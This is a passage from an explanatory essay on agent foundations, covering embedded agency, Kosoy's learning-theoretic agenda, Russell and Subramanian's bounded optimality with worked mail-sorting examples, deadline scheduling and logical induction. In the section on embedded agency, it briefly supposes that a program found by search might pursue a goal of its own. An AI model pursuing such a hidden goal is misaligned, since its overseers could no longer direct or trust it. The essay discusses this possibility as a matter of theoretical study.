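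It is easy to see why. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability that a good predictor gives to statement φ after n steps, and define another predictor by

$$Q_n(\varphi)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n\le 10^{100}\\ P_n(\varphi) & \text{if } n>10^{100}\end{cases}$$

for some false φ, such as a statement that a certain command is safe. Both predictors have the same limit, so a guarantee about the limit can't tell them apart. But no physical computer will ever reach step 10¹⁰⁰, so anyone who used the second predictor would be relying on a system that is always certain of a falsehood.

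The reviewer preferred research on whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave the example of Q-learning, a popular reinforcement learning method that overestimates how good its options are. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the system's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. With a hundred times as much data, this overestimate falls to about 0.15. With unlimited data it disappears, so someone who analyzed only that case would miss it. A later method, double Q-learning, reduces the overestimate by choosing an action with one set of estimates and scoring it with another.

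Soares replied that "Inductive Coherence" tried to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, and that he wasn't aiming for perfection. He thought work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected other machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He didn't dispute that the guarantee allows unjustified certainty on a finite budget. By Yudkowsky's rule, that complaint should become a new requirement that a predictor's confidence be reasonable at every budget it might actually have, which is close to what Sennesh had asked for.

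## The case for a general theory of resource-limited agents

Ngo's objection to Wyeth rests on the anomalies of expected utility maximisation, which he takes as clues to a better theory. An anomaly is a case where a successful theory gives an absurd answer or none at all. Ngo listed none in the thread, but Savage's problem of the bettor and the digit of π is an obvious candidate. Ngo would start with the clearest anomalies, even those with no visible bearing on safety, because the theory that explains them will probably change how people think about many other parts of agency. Researchers who choose questions for their immediate use could miss that theory.

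### The analogy with Einstein

Ngo thinks Wyeth's answer would have been wrong if a colleague had given it to physicists before Einstein who said they were confused about space and time. The colleague would have said that many equations already use space and time to make accurate predictions, and that anyone still confused should work on whatever affects a specific problem.

The advice would have sounded sensible, though. Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a moving train. The passengers find that the light reaches both ends at once. Someone on the platform sees the rear of the train moving towards the light and the front moving away from it. Light has the same speed c for everyone, so this person finds that it reaches the rear first. If half the train's length is L and its speed is v, the gap between the two arrivals is

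$$\frac{L}{c-v}-\frac{L}{c+v}=\frac{2Lv}{c^2-v^2}.$$

For a 200-metre train at 180 km/h, that is about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, too little to matter to a railway engineer. But it means that two people can disagree about whether two events happened at the same time without either being mistaken, which is impossible in Newton's physics. Practical uses came decades later. For example, satellite navigation would drift by roughly ten kilometres a day without corrections from relativity.

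Wyeth's first objection was that Einstein began with a definite problem, the constant speed of light. He thought the analogy would work better if a philosopher had discovered relativity by reasoning about the nature of time. Another commenter replied that some of Einstein's thought experiments about synchronising clocks are hard to distinguish from such reasoning. Wyeth is right that the problem was definite, but it arose within the theory and solving it met no practical need. The example therefore supports naming particular confusions, as Wyeth recommends, but not choosing them for their practical use.

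His second objection was that relativity is an unusual case, in which one elegant theory replaced another. He doubts that most scientific progress looks like this, at least outside physics. Even within physics, an anomaly doesn't always lead to a new theory. In 1846 astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by finding Neptune, and Newton's theory survived. They also looked for an unseen planet to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but never found one, because explaining it required general relativity. Nobody could have told the two cases apart in advance. Another commenter thinks flaws usually point to a better theory, which should agree with the old one once the limits on the agent disappear. This assumes that a clean theory of limited agents exists.

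### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* contains the best-known collection of anomalies. In it, Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and is outside the world he acts on, with Emmy, a robot who is part of hers. Emmy has no clear boundary where information comes in and actions go out. She is smaller than her world, can think about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of stuff as everything else.

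They object that AIXI has to be much bigger than any world it learns about, so it leaves out the case they want to understand, an agent smaller than its world. Like Yudkowsky, they don't mind that nobody can run AIXI.

Suppose Emmy can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and wants as much money as possible. Alexei would compare what he gets from each choice and take the $10. Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, and she may be able to predict it. If she is certain that she will take the $10, the usual formula for what would happen if she took the $5 breaks down:

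$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{take \$5}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and take \$5})}{P(\text{take \$5})} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Suppose it knows its own code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and takes the $10 otherwise.

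Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can prove that a proof of P would make P true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5. With a shorter search it would have taken the $10, so extra computing power makes this agent perform worse.

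Giving the agent some uncertainty about its own behaviour doesn't reliably fix this. An agent that nearly always turns left might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to go badly, so it would keep turning left. Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action at random helps in many cases, but an action can have different consequences when others can predict it. A security guard who steals once at random might get away with it, but an employer who could read the guard's code would never hire a guard who steals habitually.

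### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

Emmy's size also makes Bayesian reasoning difficult. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible descriptions of the world and rules some out as evidence comes in. Emmy can't store even one exact description of her world, because it would have to include a complete description of Emmy, so the true description is never on her list.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the agent starts with even odds, it will give odds of about 130 to 1 that the coin favours heads once there have been 12 more heads than tails. If the tossing never stops, tails will at some point be 12 ahead and the agent will be just as sure that the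 coin favours tails, and it will keep switching between these two false conclusions forever.

Some guarantees about prediction hold even when the true world isn't on the agent's list of hypotheses. If the agent starts by giving a hypothesis a weight of 1/1,024, it gives every sequence of observations at least 1/1,024 of the probability that this hypothesis gives it. Its predictions are therefore never much worse than those of its best hypothesis. But good predictions don't guarantee good actions, and the results about AIXI's actions that Demski and Garrabrant discuss all assume that the true world is on the list.

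### Four problems or one

*Embedded Agency* sorts the difficulties under decision theory, world models, trust in successors and the alignment of an agent's own subsystems. The last heading covers cases such as a house-building agent that assigns the stairs to a subsystem whose only goal is to build them. It also covers accidents, since an agent that searches a rich enough space of programs for one that works well may find one that pursues a goal of its own.

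Demski and Garrabrant treat the four problems as parts of one because each leads back to the others. For example, Bayesian updating is the main known method for keeping an agent's actions on Monday from undermining its actions on Tuesday. An agent with too little memory to update that way has a reason to distrust its later self. If it trusts that self without good reason, it may put off a task forever because it always expects its later self to do it.

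Updateless decision theory fixes some failures in decision-making, but it requires the agent to choose in advance how it will respond to everything it might observe. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 1,024 sets of responses. With a hundred observations, there are about 10³⁰. The agent has to choose among them at the start, when it knows the least and has done the least thinking.

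A third example is quantilization, a method for limiting how much a system exploits errors in its own estimates. Developers supply a range of ordinary actions whose values the system gets wrong by at most c on average. The system picks at random from the fraction f of these actions that it rates highest, so its expected overestimate is at most c/f. If c is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 when the system chooses from the top tenth and 10 when it chooses from the top thousandth. But such a system has no special reason to build successors that choose the same way, so a fix for one problem may not last once the agent can modify itself.

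These connections are a good reason not to solve the four problems in complete isolation, but they are weaker evidence that a single principle will solve them all. A car's engine and brakes also have to work together, but engineers use different theories for combustion and friction.

### Curiosity and usefulness

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last post in the series on embedded agency, says that most of these problems, including the one about the $5 note, have no direct link to a particular AI disaster. The post doesn't treat being too Bayesian as a likely way for future systems to fail. The worry is that the basic concepts people use for agents stop working once the agent is part of the world, and that developers who still rely on those concepts won't understand the powerful systems they build. Developers could build such systems without understanding them, just as evolution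 produced human brains by brute-force search.

Curiosity is useful in this research because people who need an answer for a particular purpose are tempted to build on shaky premises, whereas curious people are more likely to recheck them. MIRI doesn't offer curiosity as the ultimate reason for the research, however.

Garrabrant explained the difference in a comment on *Embedded Agents* (2018), the first post in the series. He wrote that most alignment researchers make a plan, look for flaws in it and try to fix them. He compared this to engineering, and agent foundations to science, where people build up understanding until the original problem looks easier. He illustrated this with a puzzle he once gave Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about getting a fixed number of simple robots through any maze. Hubinger proposed solutions and searched for counterexamples, much as Christiano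 does with training methods. Garrabrant tended to prove everything he could about the robots until he found a solution, though he thinks the story doesn't quite capture his approach.

Garrabrant thinks his approach is more likely to survive big changes in AI, but also more likely to help if there is plenty of time. A reader of Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) made a similar point using the example of Einstein, who noticed something strange about light at 16 and took about ten years to develop it into a publishable idea. If powerful AI arrives sooner than that, a general theory may come too late, even if the research questions were good. This risk is a stronger reason to follow Wyeth's advice than anything in the history of physics.

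### Kosoy's argument from guarantees

Vanessa Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), argues that alignment needs a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She doesn't share Ngo's dissatisfaction with expected utility, which she lists as a "nonproblem" because control theory, game theory and the theory of reinforcement learning make good use of it. The gaps she wants to fill include learning and limited computation.

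Kosoy wants a general theory partly because it would make proofs possible. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure under stated assumptions. Someone who uses their birthday as a password is still at risk, but the proof shows which assumptions to check. Kosoy wants similar proofs for AI designs, in place of a chain of informal arguments in which any step may contain an unnoticed mistake. She also thinks experiments alone can't show how a new kind of system will behave, since people need a theory to extend the results. She expects people who know the theory to reason better even when they don't calculate anything, just as understanding heat and entropy helps engineers design engines.

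A narrow theory could do much of this. The debate theorems, for instance, are proofs about one way of supervising AI. Kosoy has a separate argument for generality, which applies to any feature of intelligent agency that people don't understand. She thinks an AI system without the feature is probably too weak to protect humanity from unaligned AI. If a system has the feature, nobody knows why or how, and she thinks it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers are likely to miss it when they haven't accounted for something.

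Both halves of this argument can be challenged. The first assumes that people need an AI system that can protect them. Altair, who also works on general theory, would rather use less powerful AI as a tool for upgrading human minds. The second assumes that people can't safely tolerate what they don't understand. But Christiano looks for training methods that work whatever the networks learn, and debate is meant to produce reliable answers from systems that nobody understands. If either approach succeeds, an unexplained feature won't necessarily lead to misalignment.

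Kosoy's case for including learning is more convincing. AIXI does as well as possible on average over all computable worlds, but that doesn't guarantee a good result in the one world people live in. She wants a guarantee that an agent will come to act well in the world it is actually in, with a limit on how much experience this takes. Developers could then work out whether an AI system would learn people's values from the data they can give it. People evolved to gather berries and run away from lions, but they can also write code and design rockets, which she takes as a hint that such guarantees exist.

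Limited computation makes the guarantee harder to get, because the agent can consider only hypotheses it has time to work with, and the truth usually won't be among them. Irreversible mistakes also make it harder. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't come back. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to nothing, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. However it chooses, it loses at least half the available reward on average under at least one arrangement of the doors. Kosoy therefore thinks researchers have to change what they count as a guarantee.

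She also wants a theory that people can use to tell whether a system is an agent and what it wants. An AI system could use the same theory to learn people's values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that behaviour alone can't determine what someone wants, but Kosoy disputes this.

### What a general theory should deliver

Altair compares the theory he hopes for to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving objects, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which clarified what computers can and can't do. He keeps a list of problems to direct his work, such as how to tell whether a trained system contains an agent, and a list of examples that a new framework should clarify, including a ball rolling downhill, a bottle cap that keeps water in, and biological evolution. The new framework should also make sense of whatever older theories explain well. A commenter asked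 how anyone would know that such work was making real progress, which is a fair question because Altair expects even incremental results to take years.

According to Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, the finished theory should let people analyse threats from unaligned AI rigorously and prove that alignment methods work under clear assumptions. Together with the problems above, this suggests some tests:

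| A successful theory should | A case to try it on |
|---|---|
| Include limits on time and memory, with guarantees at budgets real machines have | The predictor that becomes reliable only after 10¹⁰⁰ steps |
| Guarantee good behaviour even when every hypothesis is slightly wrong | The fair coin |
| Cope with mistakes that nobody can undo | The two doors |
| Let agents reason about themselves and about equally complex agents | The $5 and $10 notes |
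| Allow goals about things the agent can't observe directly | The program that makes diamonds |
| Identify which systems are agents and what they want | The commuter and the two roads |
| Keep what expected utility already explains | A bet at known odds |
| Support conclusions about AI safety from assumptions people can check | An AI system that has to stay corrigible as it learns |

Passing one of these tests is much easier than passing several at once. Kosoy points out that researchers already have priors for which an agent can learn to act almost optimally in a reasonable amount of time, but these priors cover only fairly simple worlds in which every mistake can be undone. Once irreversible mistakes are possible, even getting close to the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This is true even when the agent has only a few hypotheses and all of them are deterministic.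 A theory that passes one test by assuming away the others may still be useful, but it has the same kind of value as the restricted models that Wyeth recommends.

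## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

A general theory of limited agents has to explain how long an agent should think before it acts, but deciding how long to think also takes thought. Savage's bettor faces this difficulty, known as the regress problem. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoid it by judging whole programs instead of single choices.

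### The regress problem

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In the simplest version of the problem, D₀, the options are sums of money. Nobody can compare every sum instantly, so a more realistic version, D₁, adds methods of deciding, such as copying a colleague or building a spreadsheet. D₂ adds ways of choosing between those methods, and D₃ adds ways of choosing among the ways in D₂. Each version seems to improve on the last for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop.

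The economist Barton Lipman showed that if the series continues for enough levels, typically uncountably many, the problem stops changing, so a rational agent could take the best option in that final version. Thorstad doubts that this has much to do with limited agents, because each level takes far more thought than the one before and soon adds almost nothing. Jon Elster proposed that the agent stop at some level and settle for an option that is good enough. Thorstad replies that this assumes stopping there is rational, which is what needs to be shown. The agent also needs a standard for "good enough", and it could deliberate about that too.

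A related puzzle is whether a bad choice can be rational if it came from a sensible way of deciding. Suppose a traveller books the first hotel that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and serves breakfast. This saves a lot of time, but the traveller might reject an excellent $100 hotel six miles away and then book a mediocre one for $149. Simon and most of his followers would call the booking rational because a rational procedure produced it.

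Thorstad thinks this hides a mistake. In his example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. It may be reasonable not to double-check every quick answer, since checking takes effort and most quick answers are fine. But 10 cents is still the wrong answer, and the reasoning that led to it was wrong too.

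His own solution is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if no available action has higher expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no other available way has higher expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to thinking. The traveller can therefore decide rationally and still book the wrong hotel. The regress is harmless on this view because the answer to each problem doesn't depend on solving the problems above it. Thorstad adds that people probably face only the first few levels, since they have no real control over the higher ones.

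This makes it clear what to criticise when a limited agent chooses badly. But someone building an agent needs to know which way of deciding is best, and the resources that thinking uses depend on the machine.

### From choices to programs

In 1971 I. J. Good defined a second type of rationality as maximising expected utility after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian apply his idea to a chess program with a time limit for each move. By this standard, the ideal program would examine exactly those lines of play that lead it to the best move it could find in time. Working out which lines those are may be harder than choosing a move, so a program could meet the standard only if something else directed its search without using any of its time.

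Russell and Subramanian therefore ask which program the designer should install. The time a program spends choosing what to think about counts as part of its running time, so it improves the program's results if it is well spent and worsens them otherwise. The designer doesn't have to assess each level of deliberation separately, because the final result reflects them all.

The best program may still reason about its own thinking. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) describes a method he developed that always chooses the computation it expects to improve the program's decision fastest. In chess, for example, the program wouldn't work out how to win after an obviously stupid reply, because the opponent is unlikely to make one. It avoids the regress by using estimates of each computation's value that take little computation themselves. Russell reports very good results in games, though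 he and Subramanian had earlier warned that there is no reason to think such estimates are the best possible.

Russell also argues that rational action makes no sense as a concept for a limited system, because it amounts to asking what to do when you can't calculate what to do. He thinks we can only ask how to configure the system to do best on average. Thorstad would disagree, since he calls the hotel booking irrational. But they agree that the best procedure will sometimes choose badly, and a designer can accept this without deciding whether to call the bad choices irrational.

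The definition has four ingredients. M is the machine, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability p(E). U is a utility function that scores a complete history of the world. If running program l on M in environment E produces the history h(l, M, E), the value of the program is

$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U\big(h(l, M, E)\big),$$

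and a boundedly optimal program is one with the highest value:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

A perfectly rational agent maximises the same average, but over every possible rule for turning observations into actions, including rules that no program could carry out in time. In tournament chess, a program that searched every line to the end would find a perfect first move, but only long after its clock had run out. A boundedly optimal program takes the clock into account, because U scores the whole history, including a loss on time.

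A given machine always has at least one best program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold any of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs. That number is finite, though it has about 20 million digits, so some program does at least as well as all the others. This argument doesn't show how to find that program, and Russell and Subramanian wrote that they weren't yet ready to name the best chess program.

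Comparing programs can also give different answers from comparing actions. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times. Players without limits defect in the last round because nothing follows it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But a program with fewer internal states than rounds can't count the rounds, so it can't tell which one is last. Abraham Neyman showed that players with limited memory can sustain almost complete cooperation, even if they have many more states than there are rounds, as long as the number of states doesn't grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian regard this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

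Bounded optimality avoids the regress by leaving out the work the designer does to find the best program. If the designer knew exactly what would happen in the environment, the best program might be a script that lists the right actions and involves no deliberation. A designer with limited time still has to decide how long to look for a better program, which brings back the regress. It is less serious here because the search happens once and the program may run millions of times.

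### Sorting mail before the next letter arrives

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a simple mail-sorting machine. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It jams if it hasn't finished with one letter when the next arrives. A signal announces each new letter, so the machine can avoid a jam by acting at once on the best answer it has. It scores 1 for a letter in the right bin and 0 for a letter in the wrong bin. It can also reject a letter, which scores at least as much as sending it to the wrong bin.

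The machine has several procedures for reading a postcode, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each has a running time t and a quality q, the probability that it reads the postcode correctly. A program is a list of procedures that the machine runs in order. When time runs out, the machine uses the answer from the finished procedure with the highest q.

If the machine has a fixed, known deadline, the best program is the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct, its accuracy minus the time penalty. Running a second procedure gains nothing in either case. When the deadline is uncertain, though, running a quick procedure first gives the machine an answer to fall back on if time runs out before a slower one finishes.

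Suppose a fast network takes 1 second and reads 60% of postcodes correctly, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and reads 90% correctly. Rejected letters are worth 0. The table compares a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds with one that always falls at 5 seconds.

| Program | Deadline anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds | Deadline always at 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
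| Fast network only | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Slow network only | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Slow, then fast | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 | 0.6 |

With the uncertain deadline, the machine should run the fast network and then the slow one. There is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between 1 and 6 seconds, when only the fast network has finished, and a 40% chance that it falls later, when both have. Running the fast network first delays the slow one by a second, which lowers the expected value by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. But it also provides an answer if the deadline falls between 1 and 5 seconds, which raises the expected value by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. With the fixed deadline, the machine shouldn't use this order because the slow network would finish a second too late.

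For a longer list, let Tᵢ be the time at which the i-th procedure finishes and P(t) the probability that the deadline has arrived by time t. If the procedures run in order of increasing quality, the value of the program is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[P(T_{i+1}) - P(T_i)\big]\, q_i,$$

where m is the number of procedures and P(Tₘ₊₁) counts as 1. Each procedure's quality counts for as long as its answer is the best available.

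Adding a quick procedure doesn't always help. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, one procedure takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, while another takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5. If the deadline is spread evenly over ten seconds, the slower procedure has an expected value of 0.25 by itself. Running the quicker one first gains 0.06 by providing an earlier result but loses 0.06 by delaying the better one, so the expected value is still 0.25.

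They prove that some best program always runs its procedures from the lowest quality to the highest, so the designer only has to choose which ones to include. With 40 procedures, there are still about a trillion combinations. Their algorithm avoids checking them all by building good combinations out of smaller ones. If the running times are 1, 2 and so on up to 40 seconds, it needs on the order of a million steps.

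They tested this in a simulation with 40 such networks, assuming that accuracy would rise with running time along a fixed curve. The best list and the best single network both performed best when a letter arrived every ten seconds on average. At that rate, the list did about 7% better than the single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more irregular. The 7% depends on the assumed curve, so real networks might gain more or less.

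The designer can get close to the best program with imperfect networks and imperfect estimates of their accuracy. Suppose a learning method produces networks that are within 0.01 of the best for each running time, and estimates their accuracy to within 0.01. The resulting program is then at most 0.03 worse than the best one. The networks account for 0.01 of this, and the estimates for 0.02, because the designer may overrate the chosen list by 0.01 and underrate a better one by 0.01.

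These results cover only fixed lists of ready-made procedures, and Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve among more complicated programs. They also treated learning as something that happens outside the agent. An agent that learns as it works may be too small to have a lasting best program, and would then have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete. Its designers would face the problem Tětek and colleagues studied, in which small errors grow through repeated self-modification.

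### Programs that need only a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality depends on tiny details. A program may beat an otherwise identical one by replacing a multiplication with a slightly quicker instruction. Computer scientists who compare sorting methods ignore such differences and look at how the running time grows with the length of the list. Russell and Subramanian defined asymptotic bounded optimality to ignore them too.

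Let V\*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, where n might be the number of cities on a driver's list. Program l is asymptotically boundedly optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0,$$

where kM is the same machine made k times faster. In other words, the program would match any rival in the worst case if it had a machine k times as fast as the rival's, and the same k has to work against every rival. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because the letters keep arriving at the same rate.

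This slack lets a designer write one universal program that handles every pattern of deadlines. Suppose the designer has the best program for each fixed deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. The universal program runs them in that order and, when the deadline arrives, uses the best answer so far.

To see how much faster the machine must be, suppose a rival has T seconds, where T is more than $2^{j-1}$ and at most $2^j$. The program for a deadline of $2^j$ seconds is at least as good as the rival, because it has at least as much time. The universal program has finished it after

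$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^j < 2 \cdot 2^j < 4T$$

seconds. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes it before the rival's time is up, whatever T is. If the programs on the list are themselves only asymptotically optimal, with constants of up to 3, the machine has to be 12 times as fast.

Suppose we add a third procedure, which takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7, to the 2-second and 5-second procedures from Russell and Subramanian's example. No procedure finishes within 1 second. The 2-second procedure is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second procedure is best for a deadline of 8 seconds. A program that runs the best procedure for each deadline in turn runs the 2-second procedure twice, which gains nothing, and would need 11 seconds to finish the 7-second one. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in ten seconds, this program is worth 0.16 on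 the ordinary machine, compared with 0.25 for the best program. On a machine four times as fast, it is worth about 0.55. A program designed for the faster machine would be worth about 0.58, so most of the improvement here comes from the hardware.

No schedule does better than doubling against a completely unknown deadline. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, when the elapsed time is close to b²/(b − 1) times the longest finished run. This ratio is 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3, and its minimum is 4, when b is 2. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), schedules that aren't based on a constant multiplier can't beat 4 either, and under very mild assumptions only doubling achieves it. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes the ratio as a trade-off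 between processor speed and resilience to interruptions.

Knowing something about the deadline lowers the ratio. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) build on an earlier result that a correct prediction lowers it from 4 to 2. The designer keeps the doubling schedule but times it so that a run finishes exactly at the predicted moment. If the deadline comes slightly early, that run is useless and the ratio rises back to almost 4. For a designer who knows only the probabilities of different deadlines, the paper shows that some doubling schedule has an average ratio of at most about 2.77. All these schedules still guarantee a ratio of 4 if the prediction is completely wrong.

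The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. In the mail sorter, it stops at the signal for the next letter. But if each second of delay lowers utility by a fixed amount and there is no signal, the program has no way to detect when more thinking has stopped being worthwhile. Russell and Subramanian would give it a target quality, equal to what a program designed for that time penalty would have reached when it acted. This target is an aspiration level like Simon's, and someone has to work it out in advance.

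The construction doesn't supply the programs on the list. Universal search, which runs all possible programs in parallel, can sometimes replace them when answers are easy to check, but it is usually slower by an enormous constant factor.

### Whether the advice is portable

Wyeth objects that the best program for one computer may not run on another with a different operating system. This is part of a broader worry that the best agent under one set of assumptions may not work at all under another. The objection is sound against the strict definition. A designer who knows the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer learns little from it about the best one for a phone. Russell could answer that real programs can meet a standard only if it specifies the machine, but this only explains why results for one machine don't carry over to another.

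Russell and Subramanian claim that the asymptotic version is as independent of the machine as ordinary complexity theory. One computer can often use a translator to run programs written for another's operating system. If this slows the programs down by at most a constant factor, a larger k makes up for it.

However, the definition doesn't guarantee portability by itself. Suppose the mail sorter's deadline is always 5 seconds, and on its old machine the slow network takes 10 seconds and the fast one takes 2. The fast network is then the best program, with a value of 0.6. On a machine twice as fast, the slow network finishes in time and achieves 0.9, but the fast network still achieves only 0.6, no matter how much faster the machine gets. The fast network is therefore asymptotically optimal on the old machine but not on the new one. This can't happen with a problem like sorting, where a program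 runs until it has the right answer and a faster machine lets it finish sooner.

The universal program doesn't have this weakness, at least in tasks like mail sorting, where the letter stays the same while the machine reads it. Doubling the machine's speed has the same effect as doubling every deadline, and the universal program is designed for all deadlines. It keeps moving to larger networks as long as it has time.

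Suppose an old computer and a new one can each run the other's programs at no less than a tenth of the speed. A rival program that needs T seconds on the new computer needs at most 10T on the old one. The old computer's universal program matches the rival there within four times as long, or 40T, and takes at most 400T when translated to the new computer. So it is also asymptotically optimal on the new computer, with k = 400.

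This answers Wyeth, but it has serious drawbacks. The theory treats 400 as just another constant, while an engineer with a fixed budget would consider the program useless. Some pairs of machines have no such constant. To check whether a text of n symbols reads the same in both directions, an ordinary computer needs on the order of n steps, while a machine that can only move one symbol at a time along a single tape needs on the order of n². The definition also places no requirement on environments of complexity up to n₀, which might include every environment the agent will ever meet. Unlike the strict version, which is about the speed and memory a machine actually has, the asymptotic version gives designers advice they can apply to another machine, but it may guarantee nothing at the budgets they have.

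The machine may not stay the same either. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that agents can change some of their own cognitive limits, which makes those limits part of what they optimise. For example, an AI system might be able to rent more servers. A designer could still apply the definition by taking M to be the machine the system starts with and treating the rented servers as part of its environment, but the best program would then depend on the price of servers as well as on M.

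Some of the advice holds whatever the constants or the operating system. A machine that might have to act at any moment should get a rough answer quickly, then give each new attempt twice as long as the last. This rule doesn't explain how to build the procedures that produce the answers, which is most of the difficulty of AI. Russell and Subramanian speculated that good designs would stay good over a fairly wide range of machines, provided the machines weren't too small or so powerful that perfect rationality became feasible. If they are right, designers could reuse a good design without accepting a factor of 400. Their theorems don't establish whether they are, because the only programs they work out in full are lists of ready-made procedures.

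## Theories based on learning: logical induction, bounded inductive agents and infra-Bayesianism

In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the designer knows in advance how likely each environment is, and any learning happens outside the agent. Researchers in agent foundations have since developed general theories in which the agent itself learns. These theories allow poor judgement at first but require the agent's mistakes to shrink or become rare over time, even though it can't compute everything that matters or store a full description of its world.

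### A market in mathematical statements

Savage's bettor had to decide how much to stake on a remote digit of π. If the bettor can't compute the digit, 10% seems to be the sensible probability that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer because it assumes logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard of good reasoning that allows it.

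Their reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. Each probability is the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy and sell shares at these prices. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable program searches for proofs and outputs the statements it proves. On day n, for example, it might output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n symbols.

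A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and places orders. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Let Tᵢ be everything the trader buys, sells, pays and receives on day i. Let W be any way of labelling statements true or false that agrees with the announcements up to day n and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If W is right, the trader's holdings on day n are worth

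$$W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big).$$

The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such labellings, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. Such a trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the program outputs a proof on day 20, the trader has never risked more than $10, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day.

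A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the program then outputs the statement that at least one of the two is true, the holdings are worth at least $10. *Logical Induction* counts this as a profit. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out, a market that paid out only on proof would only estimate which statements have proofs.

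### The price of a digit

To make the digits of π infeasible to compute, Garrabrant and colleagues choose the dig
positions with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. On day 3, the statement is that the 61st digit is a 7. By day 4, the position is already too large to write out in full.

Suppose the price of each day's statement stays near 15 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait for the program to work out that digit, and then sell a share in a later statement. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader receives 15 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. It never has more than one bet open, so its risk is limited while its profits keep growing. If the price stayed near 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying in the same way. The price of the nth statement on day n must therefore approach 10 cents.

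This argument assumes that the digits look random to the traders, meaning that 7s turn up one time in ten on every infinite set of days that a trader could pick out using its calculations and the market's prices. If a quick method could predict some of the digits, a trader would use it, and the prices on those days would have to change. The price of any one digit eventually moves to $0 or $1, after the program has computed it.

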